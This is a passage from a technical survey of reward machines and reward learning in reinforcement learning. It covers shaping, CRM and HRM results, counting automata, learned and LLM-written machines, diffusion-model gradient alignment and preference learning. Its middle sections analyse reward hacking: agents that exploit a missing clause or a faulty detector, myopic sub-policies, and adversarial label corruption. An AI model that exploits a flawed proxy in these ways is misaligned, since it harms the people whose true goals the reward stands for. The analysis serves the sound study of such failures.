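$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding potential-based shaping rewards leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any choice of potential. A good potential speeds up learning, and Toro Icarte and colleagues showed how to compute one from a simple reward machine without any information about the environment.

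The calculation treats each stage as if the agent could cause any event it liked in a single move. With coffee in hand, the best next event is a delivery, so *u*₁ has a value of 1. From *u*₀ the delivery is two moves away, so with γ = 0.9 its value is 0.9. The end has a value of 0. The potential is the negative of the value, which gives −0.9 for *u*₀, −1 for *u*₁ and 0 for the end. The payments follow directly:

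| Move | Calculation | Extra payment |
|---|---|---|
| Uneventful move without coffee | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Picking up the coffee | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 | 0 |
| Uneventful move with coffee | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 | 0.1 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 1.0 |
| Delivering the coffee | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 1.0 |

The agent gets slightly more reward for waiting with coffee than without it, which Toro Icarte and colleagues describe as an incentive to fetch coffee. The rewards for breaking decorations, which look like a serious mistake, arise because the proof requires all endings to have the same potential, so the designer can't mark a bad ending as worse than a good one.

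The mistake is only apparent, because the payments add up to the same amount on every path. Over an attempt of *T* moves, the potential of every stage along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(u_{t+1}) - \Phi(u_t)\right] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(u_T) - \Phi(u_0)$$

The potential is −0.9 at the start and 0 at the end, so the sum is 0.9 for every agent that finishes. It is also 0.9 for an agent that never finishes, because γ<sup>T</sup> approaches 0 as T grows.

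| Path | Extra payments, discounted | Sum | Task return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a decoration on the first move | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Wanders forever without coffee | 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.0729 + … | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Delivers in four moves | 0 + 0.09 + 0.081 + 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 1.629 |
| Delivers in ten moves | Nine smaller payments, then 0.387 | 0.9 | 0.387 | 1.287 |

An agent can collect the 0.9 all at once by breaking a decoration or gradually by wandering. Neither way is better, and the shortest delivery remains the best policy.

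The guarantee covers what the agent eventually learns, not how it behaves while learning. If every estimate starts at zero and α = 0.5, the first broken decoration raises the estimate for that move to 0.45, while an uneventful move raises its estimate to only 0.045, so for a while the agent will head for the plants. In their tabular experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues started every estimate at 2, which makes untried moves look better than those already tried.

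Reversing the sign of the potential would turn the rewards into penalties of 0.09 or 0.1 for an uneventful move and 0.9 or 1.0 for a broken decoration. Every path would lose 0.9 in total, and the ranking of policies would again stay the same.

### Results in the gridworlds and the water world

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in the office gridworld on four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, patrolling A, B, C and D, and delivering both coffee and mail. The agents switched to the next task after each attempt. The researchers ran 60 independent trials and measured the average reward per step as a fraction of what an optimal policy earns.

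CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and was far ahead of the baseline. HRM learned even faster at first but levelled off below the optimum. Shaping helped CRM and the baseline but made HRM worse, and the researchers were not certain why. In another 60 trials on only the combined coffee and mail task, CRM still beat the baseline, but by a smaller margin. The smaller margin makes sense, because an agent with four tasks can use each move to learn about the stages of all four machines.

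An agent whose performance levels off below the optimum can still be very close to it. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a policy that takes 104 steps to finish a task when an optimal policy takes 100. Its reward per step is 96 percent of the optimum, but its discounted return is only 66 percent of the optimum with γ = 0.9 and 41 percent with γ = 0.8. They chose reward per step for their graphs because it doesn't exaggerate small delays.

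The differences between the methods were wider in a larger gridworld based on Minecraft. It has ten tasks. To make a bridge, for example, the agent must fetch iron and wood in either order and then use a factory. The researchers ran six trials on each of ten random maps. The methods ranked in the same order as in the office, but rewards were so rare that the baseline was unlikely to learn from them.

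In the *water world*, coloured balls move around a box and bounce off its walls, and the agent has to touch them in a certain order. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a neural network replaces the table of estimates and the convergence proof no longer applies. CRM still did best over ten tasks and ten maps with two trials each, and HRM again learned quickly at first but finished lower. Shaping made every method worse here, even though it doesn't change the best policy. CRM performed about as well as QRM, but it needed a network with 1,024 units per layer, while QRM's smaller networks each had 64 units per layer.

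### A running robot and the cost in computation

The hardest tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. At each step, the agent chooses how much force to apply to each joint, so the number of possible actions is infinite. The underlying learning method was DDPG, a standard off-policy method for such problems.

In one task, the robot ran back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. The reward was 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for large forces. By the end of training, CRM completed about 9 laps and HRM about 6, averaged over 20 runs. Plain DDPG was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation. CRM learned to brake before each turn, while HRM ran past the point at full speed and then had to slow down. CRM does well here because it can learn from a robot stumbling in the wrong direction, which is progress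 towards the other point.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed another HalfCheetah task to suit HRM. The robot runs past a line of markers, B to F, and receives a reward of 1,000 only at F. Imagining a different stage helps the robot little near the start, because no stage offers a large reward there. HRM gives each sub-policy a bonus for reaching its marker, and running straight for the next marker is also nearly the best way to reach F. Over 20 runs, HRM learned to reach F in under 90 steps. CRM reached F in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

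CRM and HRM save moves but often need more computation. CRM makes one update per stage for each move, and HRM makes one per transition. With several tasks, they do this for the stages and transitions of every machine. The average running times were:

| Experiment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like world, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
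| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| HalfCheetah, reaching F | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

In the water world with a single task, the times were close, at 3.1 hours for the baseline, 3.4 for CRM and 3.8 for HRM. The updates can also run in parallel on a larger processor. Using more computation to reduce the number of moves seems worthwhile for a physical robot, which wears out and can't practise faster than real time. In a fast simulator, where a move takes almost no time, the baseline can make many more moves while CRM does its calculations. The extra moves don't help when the baseline never finds a reward, as with the HalfCheetah laps.

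These results show the value of a correct machine with reliable detectors. The researchers wrote the machines themselves and assumed that the labelling function was always correct. They acknowledged that this assumption is unrealistic for many real problems.

### Tasks that require counting

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) removed the limit on counting. A *counting reward automaton* is a reward machine with one or more counters. Each transition can add to or subtract from a counter, and the next stage can depend on whether a counter is at zero.

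In one example, the agent must observe the letter A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as it saw A. An automaton with two stages and one counter can specify this task. For the sequence A, A, B, C, C, the counter rises to 2, B moves the automaton to its second stage, and the two Cs bring the counter back to 0, which earns the reward. An ordinary reward machine would need separate stages for one A, two As, three As and so on, up to some fixed maximum.

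Bester and colleagues also extended the office gridworld. The agent collects all the mail, makes one coffee for each person who has mail, and delivers everything. The amount of mail varies between attempts. Their automaton needs three ordinary stages and two counters. The equivalent reward machine needs a stage for each combination of subtask and counter values, so it grows with the largest possible amount of mail. These machines would be hard for a person to check, and Bester and colleagues had to write complex programs to generate them. Designers who can't check the reward function they show to the agent lose one of the main benefits of writing it as a diagram.

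Their learning method, counterfactual Q-learning, works like CRM but goes through every combination of stage and counter values after each move. It converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning. The agent still needs an estimate for every counter value that can arise, so the learning problem is not as small as the diagram. Bester and colleagues keep the number of counter values finite by limiting the length of an attempt, and they suggest going through only the values the agent has encountered so far.

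Over 40 trials on a counting task, their agent needed fewer moves than CRM. Part of the advantage comes from the set-up, since one automaton covered every sequence length while CRM had to learn a separate policy for each. On a task without counting, delivering one item of mail, the two methods performed about equally well over ten trials. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also goes beyond finite machines, but with a pushdown automaton, which uses a stack as memory.

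### Machines that nobody wrote by hand

Writing a reward machine takes expertise, so researchers have looked for ways to obtain one automatically. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, among others, had agents infer the stages from their own experience. Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings of an expert instead. Their method searches for a small machine that predicts which events follow which in the recordings, then fits rewards to its stages that make the expert's behaviour likely. In the office gridworld, the method learned all four multi-stage tasks, while two older methods for inferring rewards failed on every one. All three methods succeeded on a simple task of walking to D.

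An agent can use the structure of an inferred reward machine just as it would use one written by a programmer, but the inferred machine is a reconstruction of the reward function. Saqur and colleagues also had to supply the labelling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues had listed learning the machine and its detectors together as an open problem, and suggested that solving it might require a version of the machine that works with gradient-based training. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) belongs to that line of work, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) deals with detectors that make mistakes.

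Large language models can produce a machine more directly, from a description of the task. Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, gave GPT-4o a written description and a picture of the environment. The model produced the machine, the Python code for its labelling function, and a short instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticised the result over several rounds. People also corrected the machines for two of the gridworld tasks and adjusted the reward values for the robot tasks.

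The agents then earned rewards for completing subtasks as well as the original reward for finishing. On three long gridworld tasks with locked doors and hidden keys, only the agent with a machine learned anything, and it came close to the maximum reward. In a three-dimensional world like Minecraft, agents had to mine a diamond, which first requires wood, stone and iron. An agent with a machine consistently completed the sequence, while the same learning method without one made almost no progress. These comparisons used only three random seeds, but the gaps were very large.

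These rewards don't follow the potential formula exactly, so Creus Castanyer and colleagues set their own conditions to keep the best policy unchanged. No loop through the machine may bring a net gain, and the final reward must exceed anything the agent can collect without finishing. In one of their machines, the agent receives 0.1 for picking up a key and −0.1 for losing it, so it can't accumulate reward by repeatedly picking up the same key.

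The written instructions also address how an agent can cope with a reward machine it has never seen, a problem that Toro Icarte and colleagues had left open. The policy receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, and instructions with similar meanings have similar encodings. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a new combination of their subtasks without further training.

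*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-interpreting model as the labelling function, so the system needs no access to the environment's internal data. To test how reliably a language model writes the machines, the researchers had it attempt 12 tasks ten times each. Of the 120 machines, 114 behaved exactly like an expert's and six were malformed. When the researchers supplied the list of events, all 120 were correct. Most of these tasks, such as going to a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one, can be described in one sentence.

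Parac and colleagues trained the agents with machines written by experts, so the success rates don't reflect any errors in writing the machines. The agents succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of attempts in a gridworld, 53 to 98 percent with a simulated robot arm, and 56 to 93 percent in a three-dimensional world. The same image model did much worse when it had to judge the whole task at once. On the task with the three triangles, agents trained on its judgments succeeded 14 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for those trained with a machine.

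These agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, which the image model labelled once for each environment. The researchers then ran the labels through a different machine for each task to get new rewards from the same recordings. Like CRM, this method uses one recorded move to answer many reward queries, but the answers are for different tasks instead of different stages.

A smaller experiment by Parac and colleagues suggests why the machine helps so much. They asked the image model to estimate progress from the frames of 200 perfect runs of the task "reach a triangle, then a circle", shown in random order. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order of the frames. The correlation rose to 0.88 when the environment coloured visited objects yellow, and to 0.99 when the researchers split each run at the moment the agent reached the triangle. For "reach a red object or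 a triangle", which requires no memory, asking about each condition separately made almost no difference (0.94 compared with 0.93). On these simple tasks, the image model was good at recognising what a frame showed, and the machine helped mainly by keeping track of what had already happened.

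## What happens when the readable reward function is wrong

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular CRM converges to an optimal policy for whatever reward machine the designer supplies. Ordinary Q-learning has the same guarantee. If the machine describes the wrong task, both agents move towards the same wrong behaviour, and the faster learner should normally reach it first.

### A coffee task without the decoration clause

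If the programmer forgets about the decorations when writing the machine for the coffee task, the machine has no rows for broken decorations. Walking over a potted plant then falls under "anything else", so the attempt continues with a reward of 0, just as it does on bare floor. A delivery earns the reward of 1 whatever the agent stepped on.

A machine might have two sensible routes across a map: a clean one that takes 8 steps, and a shorter one that takes 6 but breaks a decoration at step 3. With γ = 0.9, the machine's reward is worth 0.9⁷ (about 0.48) on the clean route and 0.9⁵ (about 0.59) on the shorter one. If the owner's true loss from the broken decoration is 1, its discounted value is 0.9², or 0.81.

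| Route | Proxy return | Discounted damage | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 8 steps | 0.478 | 0 | 0.478 |
| Over the plant, 6 steps | 0.590 | 0.81 | −0.22 |

The shortcut would be right only if the owner valued the plant at less than about 0.14, roughly a seventh of the value of a coffee. Changing γ doesn't help, because the shorter route has the higher proxy return for every γ between 0 and 1.

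*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates reward hacks that exploit a flawed reward from those that exploit a badly constrained environment, but calls the boundary fuzzy. The usual remedy for a flawed reward is to revise what the agent gets rewarded for, and for a loose environment it is to fix the bugs or enforce the missing constraints. Either remedy could apply to the plant example, since the programmer can restore the clause or somebody can put a fence around the plant.

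### Does the agent find the shortcut sooner?

A small calculation suggests that CRM helps the agent learn the shorter route in fewer trips. Suppose this route reaches the coffee at step 4 and the office two steps later, and every estimate starts at zero. In ordinary Q-learning, information about the reward moves back one step per trip, so the agent needs six trips along this route before the estimate for the first step rises above zero. With CRM, the agent can learn the last two steps while it moves around without coffee, so it needs only four trips. An agent that practised only the clean route, with the same two steps at the end, would need eight trips with ordinary Q-learning and six with CRM.

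CRM therefore speeds up learning of both routes, and the shortcut has an advantage under either method because it is shorter. When the clause is present, CRM also helps protect the plant. In the tabular experiments, every estimate starts at 2 and the learning rate is 0.5. With these settings and the correct machine, breaking a decoration once lowers the estimate for that step from 2 to 1. CRM makes this correction for both stages at once, so the agent can learn from a mistake it made without coffee to avoid the plant when it has coffee. With the clause missing, the same step lowers the estimate only to 1.9, as a step on bare floor does.

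Still, this is an inference from the proof and the learning speeds, and there is little direct evidence for it. The experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues don't provide any, because they score each agent on the reward machine's own reward. An agent could get a perfect score by that measure even if it broke every decoration. A proper, easy test would be to delete the clause from the office gridworld, train a CRM agent and a baseline agent for the same number of moves, and count the decorations each one breaks.

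On hard tasks, a faster learner may also exploit an error that a slower one would never learn to exploit. The baseline never learned to run the HalfCheetah laps, so an error in that task's reward machine would have done no harm, whereas CRM could have learned to exploit it. But an exploit that appears early in training is easier to catch than one that appears after the designers have stopped looking. Whether faster learning is worse therefore depends largely on whether anyone is watching the agent's behaviour as well as its score.

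### Sub-policies that look no further than their subgoal

HRM, which trains a separate sub-policy for each transition in the reward machine, can fail even when the machine is correct. Suppose one of the two coffee squares in the office gridworld is 2 moves from the agent and 8 from the office, while the other is 4 moves from the agent and 2 from the office. The sub-policy for fetching coffee earns the same bonus of 1 at either square, although the whole trip takes 10 moves through the first and 6 through the second.

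| Coffee square | Discounted bonus for the sub-policy | Return from the whole delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Near the agent (2 + 8 moves) | 0.900 | 0.387 |
| Near the office (4 + 2 moves) | 0.729 | 0.590 |

The sub-policy goes to the nearer square and loses about a third of the return available from the task. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because it chooses between transitions and both squares trigger the same one, so it can decide to fetch coffee but not where. A designer could give each square its own stage in the machine so that the higher-level policy could choose between them, but this would make the machine larger, and the designer would need to know in advance that the choice matters.

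Toro Icarte and colleagues call these sub-policies myopic. The same myopia made the HRM robot overshoot its turning points, because its sub-policies received no reward for being ready to turn.

This is Goodhart's law on a small scale. The bonus is a proxy for progress on the whole task, and the sub-policy optimises it past the point where doing so advances that task. The designer's specification contains no error, but the learning method created the proxy when it used the machine to divide up the work.

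With the correct machine, breaking a decoration ends the attempt, so the coffee sub-policy loses its bonus if it steps on one. In the gridworld experiments, this was the sub-policy's only reason to avoid decorations, because the penalty for triggering the wrong transition was 0. When the clause is missing, the sub-policy walks straight over the plant to the nearest coffee.

### One label and every stage

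A correctly specified reward machine can also give the wrong rewards if the labelling function that supplies its events makes mistakes. CRM is particularly vulnerable to these mistakes because it uses each false label in its calculations for every stage.

Suppose the detector wrongly reports "office" when the agent steps onto the mail point carrying nothing. The baseline agent learns nothing false, because the office has no effect in the stage without coffee. CRM also wrongly computes that the same step with coffee would have earned 1, and raises its estimate for that case from 0 to 0.5. In the four-task version of the gridworld, three of the machines reward arriving at the office, so the one mistake affects all three.

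Later visits with correct labels will pull the estimate down again. But if the reward itself comes from the detector, even a rare error can be worth exploiting. Say the detector wrongly reports "office" on 5 percent of moves at one spot beside a wall. An agent with coffee can stay there by walking into the wall over and over. Its expected return *V* satisfies

$$V = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.9 \times V$$

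which gives *V* ≈ 0.345. An honest delivery that takes 12 more moves is worth 0.9¹¹, or 0.314. From that far away, the best policy for the proxy is to stand by the wall and wait for the false alarm.

Errors in the other direction can weaken a clause that the designer remembered to include. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* reports a test in the office gridworld that used simple classifiers, trained on 1,000 random attempts, as the detectors. On the F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed events and is 1 for a perfect detector, the coffee detector averaged 0.94 and the office detector 0.72. The decoration detector, which the clause protecting the plants relied on, was the worst, averaging 0.59.

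With the clause in place, the shortcut earns the agent 0.590 if the detector misses the broken plant and 0 otherwise. The shortcut therefore beats the clean route's 0.478 only if the chance of a miss is above 81 percent. The clause works even with a poor detector, provided the misses are random. If the detector fails every time on one particular plant in a dark corner, the agent will learn to go over that plant, and the detector's good average score will not reveal the problem.

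### Learning with unreliable detectors

The same paper proposes Prob-IRM, a method for agents that must infer the machine as well as use it. The agent keeps a probability for each stage, known as its belief, rather than committing to one. If the detector gives "coffee" a probability of 0.65 when the agent lands on a coffee square, the agent assigns about 65 percent to the stage where it has coffee and 35 percent to the stage where it doesn't. Its reward for a move is the rise in the probability that it has completed the task, minus the rise in the probability that it has failed.

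The experiments compared Prob-IRM with an older learner that treats every label as correct. With perfect detectors, both learned all three office tasks. When the detector for the first event in each task was 80 or 90 percent accurate, the older learner performed much worse and failed to learn the patrol of A, B, C and D. Prob-IRM delivered coffee, and coffee with mail, about as reliably as an agent with a correct handwritten machine, though it took longer to train. It also learned the patrol at 90 percent accuracy, but at 80 percent its average performance fell because of one especially difficult set of maps.

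Longer tasks were much harder. With all detectors 80 percent accurate, performance was high for patrols of up to three stops, began to fall at four, and collapsed at five. To learn the machine, the agent needs some successful attempts with correct labels, which quickly become rare as patrols get longer. The detections that the task requires are all correct 51 percent of the time for three stops and 33 percent for five. An error on any of the many moves between stops can also corrupt the record of labels.

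Surprisingly, the learned machine outperformed the handwritten one when the coffee, decoration and office detectors were all unreliable. On every move there was a small chance that the detectors reported both coffee and office, and in the handwritten machine those chances added up to a growing belief that the task was complete. An attempt ends once the agent gives the final stages a probability of at least 50 percent, so some attempts stopped before the agent had finished. This belief grew more slowly in the learned machine. A machine that describes the task faithfully is therefore not always the best one to use with faulty detectors, although a designer may find it harder to explain the learned machine's form.

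### Digging the same hole twice

An agent wrongly accumulates small chances when it treats repeated readings as independent evidence. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't tell gold from iron pyrite and has only an estimate of the chance that each cell contains gold.

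Suppose the agent digs in a cell with an estimated 0.3 chance of containing gold. If it digs there again and treats the second attempt as new evidence, its belief that it has gold rises to 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. After ten digs, the belief is 0.97. The real chance is still 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contained gold. Li and colleagues observed agents doing this, digging repeatedly in one place before setting off for the depot.

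A cruder method treats the more likely label as certain. One cell had an estimated 0.6 chance of gold but contained pyrite. Agents using this method typically dug there, counted the gold as found, and went straight to the depot.

The other two environments where they describe this behaviour are small simulated worlds seen through a camera. In one, the agent drives along a road to fetch a package and is penalised after it gets home if it ran a red light. The camera faces forwards, so an agent that reverses through the junction can't see the light. Because the light is red less than half the time, the crude method then always concludes that no violation took place. Agents using this method learned to reverse through the junction, including on red. In the other environment, the agent has to make sure that three kitchen chores are done, each of which has a one in three chance of being done at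 the start. Agents that treated every moment as fresh evidence wandered about outside the kitchen. After ten steps without opening the door, such an agent puts the chance that any given chore is done at 98 percent.

These behaviours look like reward hacking, but Li and colleagues trained the agents on the true reward, and the behaviours earned less of it. The proxy was right, but the agents misjudged which stage they were in. If the reward had come from the agents' own beliefs, as in Prob-IRM, digging the same hole ten times would have been an effective way to collect it.

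Their remedy is a network that estimates the current stage from the whole history of observations, so it can learn that a second dig in the same cell adds nothing. Averaged over eight runs, agents with this network did almost as well as agents with perfect labels in every environment. An agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress. The network needs training examples marked with the correct stage (2,000 attempts per environment in the three larger tests). Li and colleagues warn that it could do badly when an important transition rarely appears in those examples.

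### Deliberate interference with the labels

An outsider can also corrupt the labels on purpose. In the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari (2023) trained agents with reward machines in three simulated buildings, then interfered with their detectors by inserting false events or hiding real ones. Because the attacks came after training, they didn't alter what the agents had learned, only their record of which stage they were in.

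The damage varied widely between buildings. Random false events badly disrupted the agents in one building but rarely stopped those in another. Hiding real events generally did less harm than inventing false ones. Choosing targets carefully made the hiding attacks far more effective, and some agents never left their starting room. However, these targeted attacks usually had to alter most of the labels, which a designer who checked the detectors might well notice.

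The most robust agents produced the most instructive failures. Each agent had to read an instruction that specified which symbol to collect and where. A false event at the moment of reading could move the machine to the stage for a different instruction. The agent then collected the wrong symbol about as quickly as it would have collected the right one, and later noise made no difference because the machine had already changed stages. The agent appeared to be working properly, unlike an agent with a damaged policy, which tends to look broken.

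### Following the gradient of a reward model

A learned reward model is usually a neural network. It has no stages or clauses for an agent to use, but it can be read in another way. For any input, a program can calculate the gradient, which lists how the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. With query-only access, an image generator receives only a score for its picture, such as 6.1. With the gradient, it also receives information about which parts of the picture to alter, and in which direction, to raise that score.

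In 2023, two groups used this to adjust diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps. Clark, Vicol and colleagues called their method DRaFT, and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues called theirs AlignProp. Both use an update of the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0}\, r(x_0, c)$$

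where θ stands for the generator's weights, *c* is the written prompt, *x*₀ is the finished image and η sets the size of the change. The last factor is the reward model's gradient with respect to the image. The factor in brackets describes how the image depends on the weights, and computing it means working backwards through the steps that produced the image. Since that takes a great deal of memory, both groups also tried going back through only some of the steps.

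Clark and colleagues reported that learning was more than 200 times faster than with a reinforcement learning method that could only query the reward, and Prabhudesai and colleagues reported a speed-up of about 25 times. The difference between the two figures shows how much such ratios depend on the set-up.

A simplified case shows why the gradient helps so much. Suppose the generator produces *d* numbers and the reward is their weighted sum, with weights *w*. The gradient is then *w*, which can be found exactly in one calculation. A query-only learner has to add random noise ε to the output, see how the reward changes, and estimate the direction as (*w* · ε)ε. This estimate is right on average, but its expected squared error is (*d* + 1)‖*w*‖². Stable Diffusion, the image generator in these experiments, works with a compressed image of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so a query-only learner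 would need to average more than 16,000 queries before the typical error was as small as the gradient. In practice it needs far fewer, because a rough direction is often enough to make progress.

The two estimates agree on average, so both learners maximize the same proxy. Like CRM, gradient access mainly changes how soon the agent reaches the proxy's optimum. A reward model's optimum can be strange. Suppose the model gives a weight of 1 to a feature that people care about and 0.01 to each of 16,383 other features that nobody would notice. A step along the gradient changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The unnoticed features then add 16,383 × 0.01², or 1.64, to the score for every 1 added by the feature people care about, which is 62 percent of the total gain.

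In the image experiments, the generated images visibly lost variety. Clark and colleagues found that after long training on a score for aesthetic appeal, the generator produced very similar pictures. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that when they backpropagated through all the generation steps, the generator came to make the same image whatever the prompt. A reward model that scores one image at a time doesn't penalize similarity between images, so the highest average score comes from always producing the top-scoring image, just as the language model with three answers ended up giving only one of them. AlignProp reduced the problem by randomly varying how many steps it backpropagated through. Stopping training early also helps, and it matters more here because there is less time to notice the decline.

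The problem persisted in 2025. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues argued that methods confined to the last few steps of image generation over-optimise those steps, and they proposed a way to apply the reward at any step. Better use of the gradient was not enough on its own, so they also adjusted the reward during training by comparing its scores under contrasting descriptions of the image.

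### What people can read

Supporters of readable reward functions can reply that people can read them too. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, argue that a black-box reward function doesn't show why it gives a reward, which makes it harder to interpret and slower to learn from. The coffee machine fits in a table of six rows, so a colleague who knows about the plants can see in a minute that they are missing. The same omission would be harder to spot in a learned reward model with millions of weights.

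Before training starts, a designer can check the proxy more effectively than by proofreading it. Given the machine and a map of the building, a program can compute the best route under the proxy, and the designer can look at where it goes. If the route crosses a plant, the proxy is missing something. The designer of a physical robot may not have a map, but even a rough simulation could expose a shortcut as obvious as this one.

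The error is also easy to correct. Once the designer has restored the clause, an off-policy method such as CRM can recompute the reward for every recorded move, as long as the records show where the decorations were. The agent keeps its knowledge of the building and has to revise only what it learned about the reward.

Omissions are harder to see than errors. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had a language model criticise their generated machines, and told it to confirm that each machine dealt with every possible change in the key conditions, either explicitly or under a catch-all "else" row. The faulty coffee machine passes that check, since "anything else" covers a broken plant. They also told the critic to look for missing conditions, suggest penalties for failures that were penalised too lightly, and make sure the reward sizes left no room for reward hacking. These further instructions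 could catch the error, but only if the critic has information that there are plants in the building and that somebody cares about them.

Reward functions also become harder to read as tasks grow. Li and colleagues left the machine for their kitchen task out of the paper because of its size, even though it has only nine stages. Donnelly and colleagues propose a more expressive language that, like counting reward automata, lets designers include conditions an ordinary machine can't express. With either approach, the result is harder to check than a small diagram.

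An image generator can use the gradient of a learned reward model to find precisely how to raise its score, but the gradient doesn't give designers a list of conditions to check. Before training, designers can follow the gradient themselves by adjusting a few hundred images to raise their scores and looking at the results. If the images turn garish or start to look alike, the reward model needs more work. Finding neither problem is weaker evidence that the model is sound, because training will optimize the score much harder than this test does.

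## How an agent chooses the questions that train its reward model

A designer who adjusts a few hundred images to see what a reward model favours is choosing which cases a person looks at. An agent can make that choice throughout training, usually to learn more from each answer, because people judge slowly. The choice also determines which of the reward model's mistakes a person sees.

### A small average error in the wrong place

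Suppose one situation makes up 1 percent of a reward model's training data, and the reward model scores it 1 when the true reward is 0. Every other score is correct. The model's average error on the training data is only 0.01, but it rises to 1 under a policy that always seeks out this situation. If the best alternative has a true reward of 0.9, an agent that follows this policy loses 0.9 in true reward to gain 0.1 in predicted reward.

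Write μ(*z*) for the share of the training data that comes from situation *z*, π(*z*) for the share of the policy's time spent there, and *r̂* for the reward model's score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\,|\hat r(z)-r(z)| \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\,|\hat r(z)-r(z)|, \qquad C=\max_z \frac{\pi(z)}{\mu(z)}$$

In the example *C* is 100, and 100 × 0.01 gives the policy's error of 1. To guarantee an error below 0.1 for this policy, the designers would need an average error on the data below 0.001. No fixed target is safe for every dataset, because the reward model can be completely wrong about any situation whose share of the data is smaller than the average error they accept. If a situation never appears in the data, even zero training error doesn't limit the model's error there. A policy trained on a reward model with low training error can therefore have high *regret*, the true return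 a policy loses compared with the best policy.

People who compare two answers reveal only the difference between their rewards, so the theory of preference learning uses a version of *C* for differences. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) defines it for a policy π, a baseline policy π′ and data distribution μ. With Δ<sub>r</sub> for the difference in reward between answers *y* and *y′* under a reward function *r*, and Δ* for the true difference, it is

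$$C_\mu^{\pi} = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\left[\Delta^{*}-\Delta_{r}\right]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[(\Delta^{*}-\Delta_{r})^{2}\right]}}\right\}$$

The numerator is the error in comparing the two policies, the denominator is the typical error on the data, and the supremum covers every reward function the model might have learned. In the example, suppose π avoids the rare situation and π′ seeks it out, so the numerator is 1. Exactly one of two random samples comes from the rare situation 1.98 percent of the time, so the denominator is √0.0198, or about 0.141. The error in comparing these policies is therefore about 7.1 times the typical error on the data.

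Language models can move far from their data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the KL divergence from the starting model can exceed 25 during training. At a divergence of 25, a typical answer from the trained model is about e²⁵, or 72 billion, times as likely as it was at the start. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) describes an extreme case in which the data omit one response and its learned reward grows without limit. Training then puts all the probability on that response despite the KL penalty.

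Real reward models give bounded scores, and the paper proves that this lets a language model do well without data on every possible response. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy shows roughly how much the bound helps. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, no response can become more than e^(2/λ) times as likely as it was under the starting model, where λ is the weight on the KL penalty. That limit is about 55 when λ is 0.5, but about 485 million when λ is 0.1. Direct alignment methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) have no such natural bound, because their implicit reward comes from the language model's own probabilities.

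The other remedy is to collect new data on the behavior the policy produces. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* proves that a learner that explores deliberately doesn't need good coverage in its starting data.

### Comparing clips of the agent's own behaviour

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for learning from comparisons. The agent controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game without seeing the true reward. From time to time, a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that they were equal, or that they couldn't be compared. A reward model learned from these judgements while the agent trained on the model's current predictions.

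The reward model predicts the chance that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² from the total reward it assigns to each:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}{\exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^1) + \exp \sum \hat r(\sigma^2)}$$

If the totals for two clips are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 73 percent. If the person picks the second, training pulls the totals towards each other. This prediction rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which later work on language models also uses.

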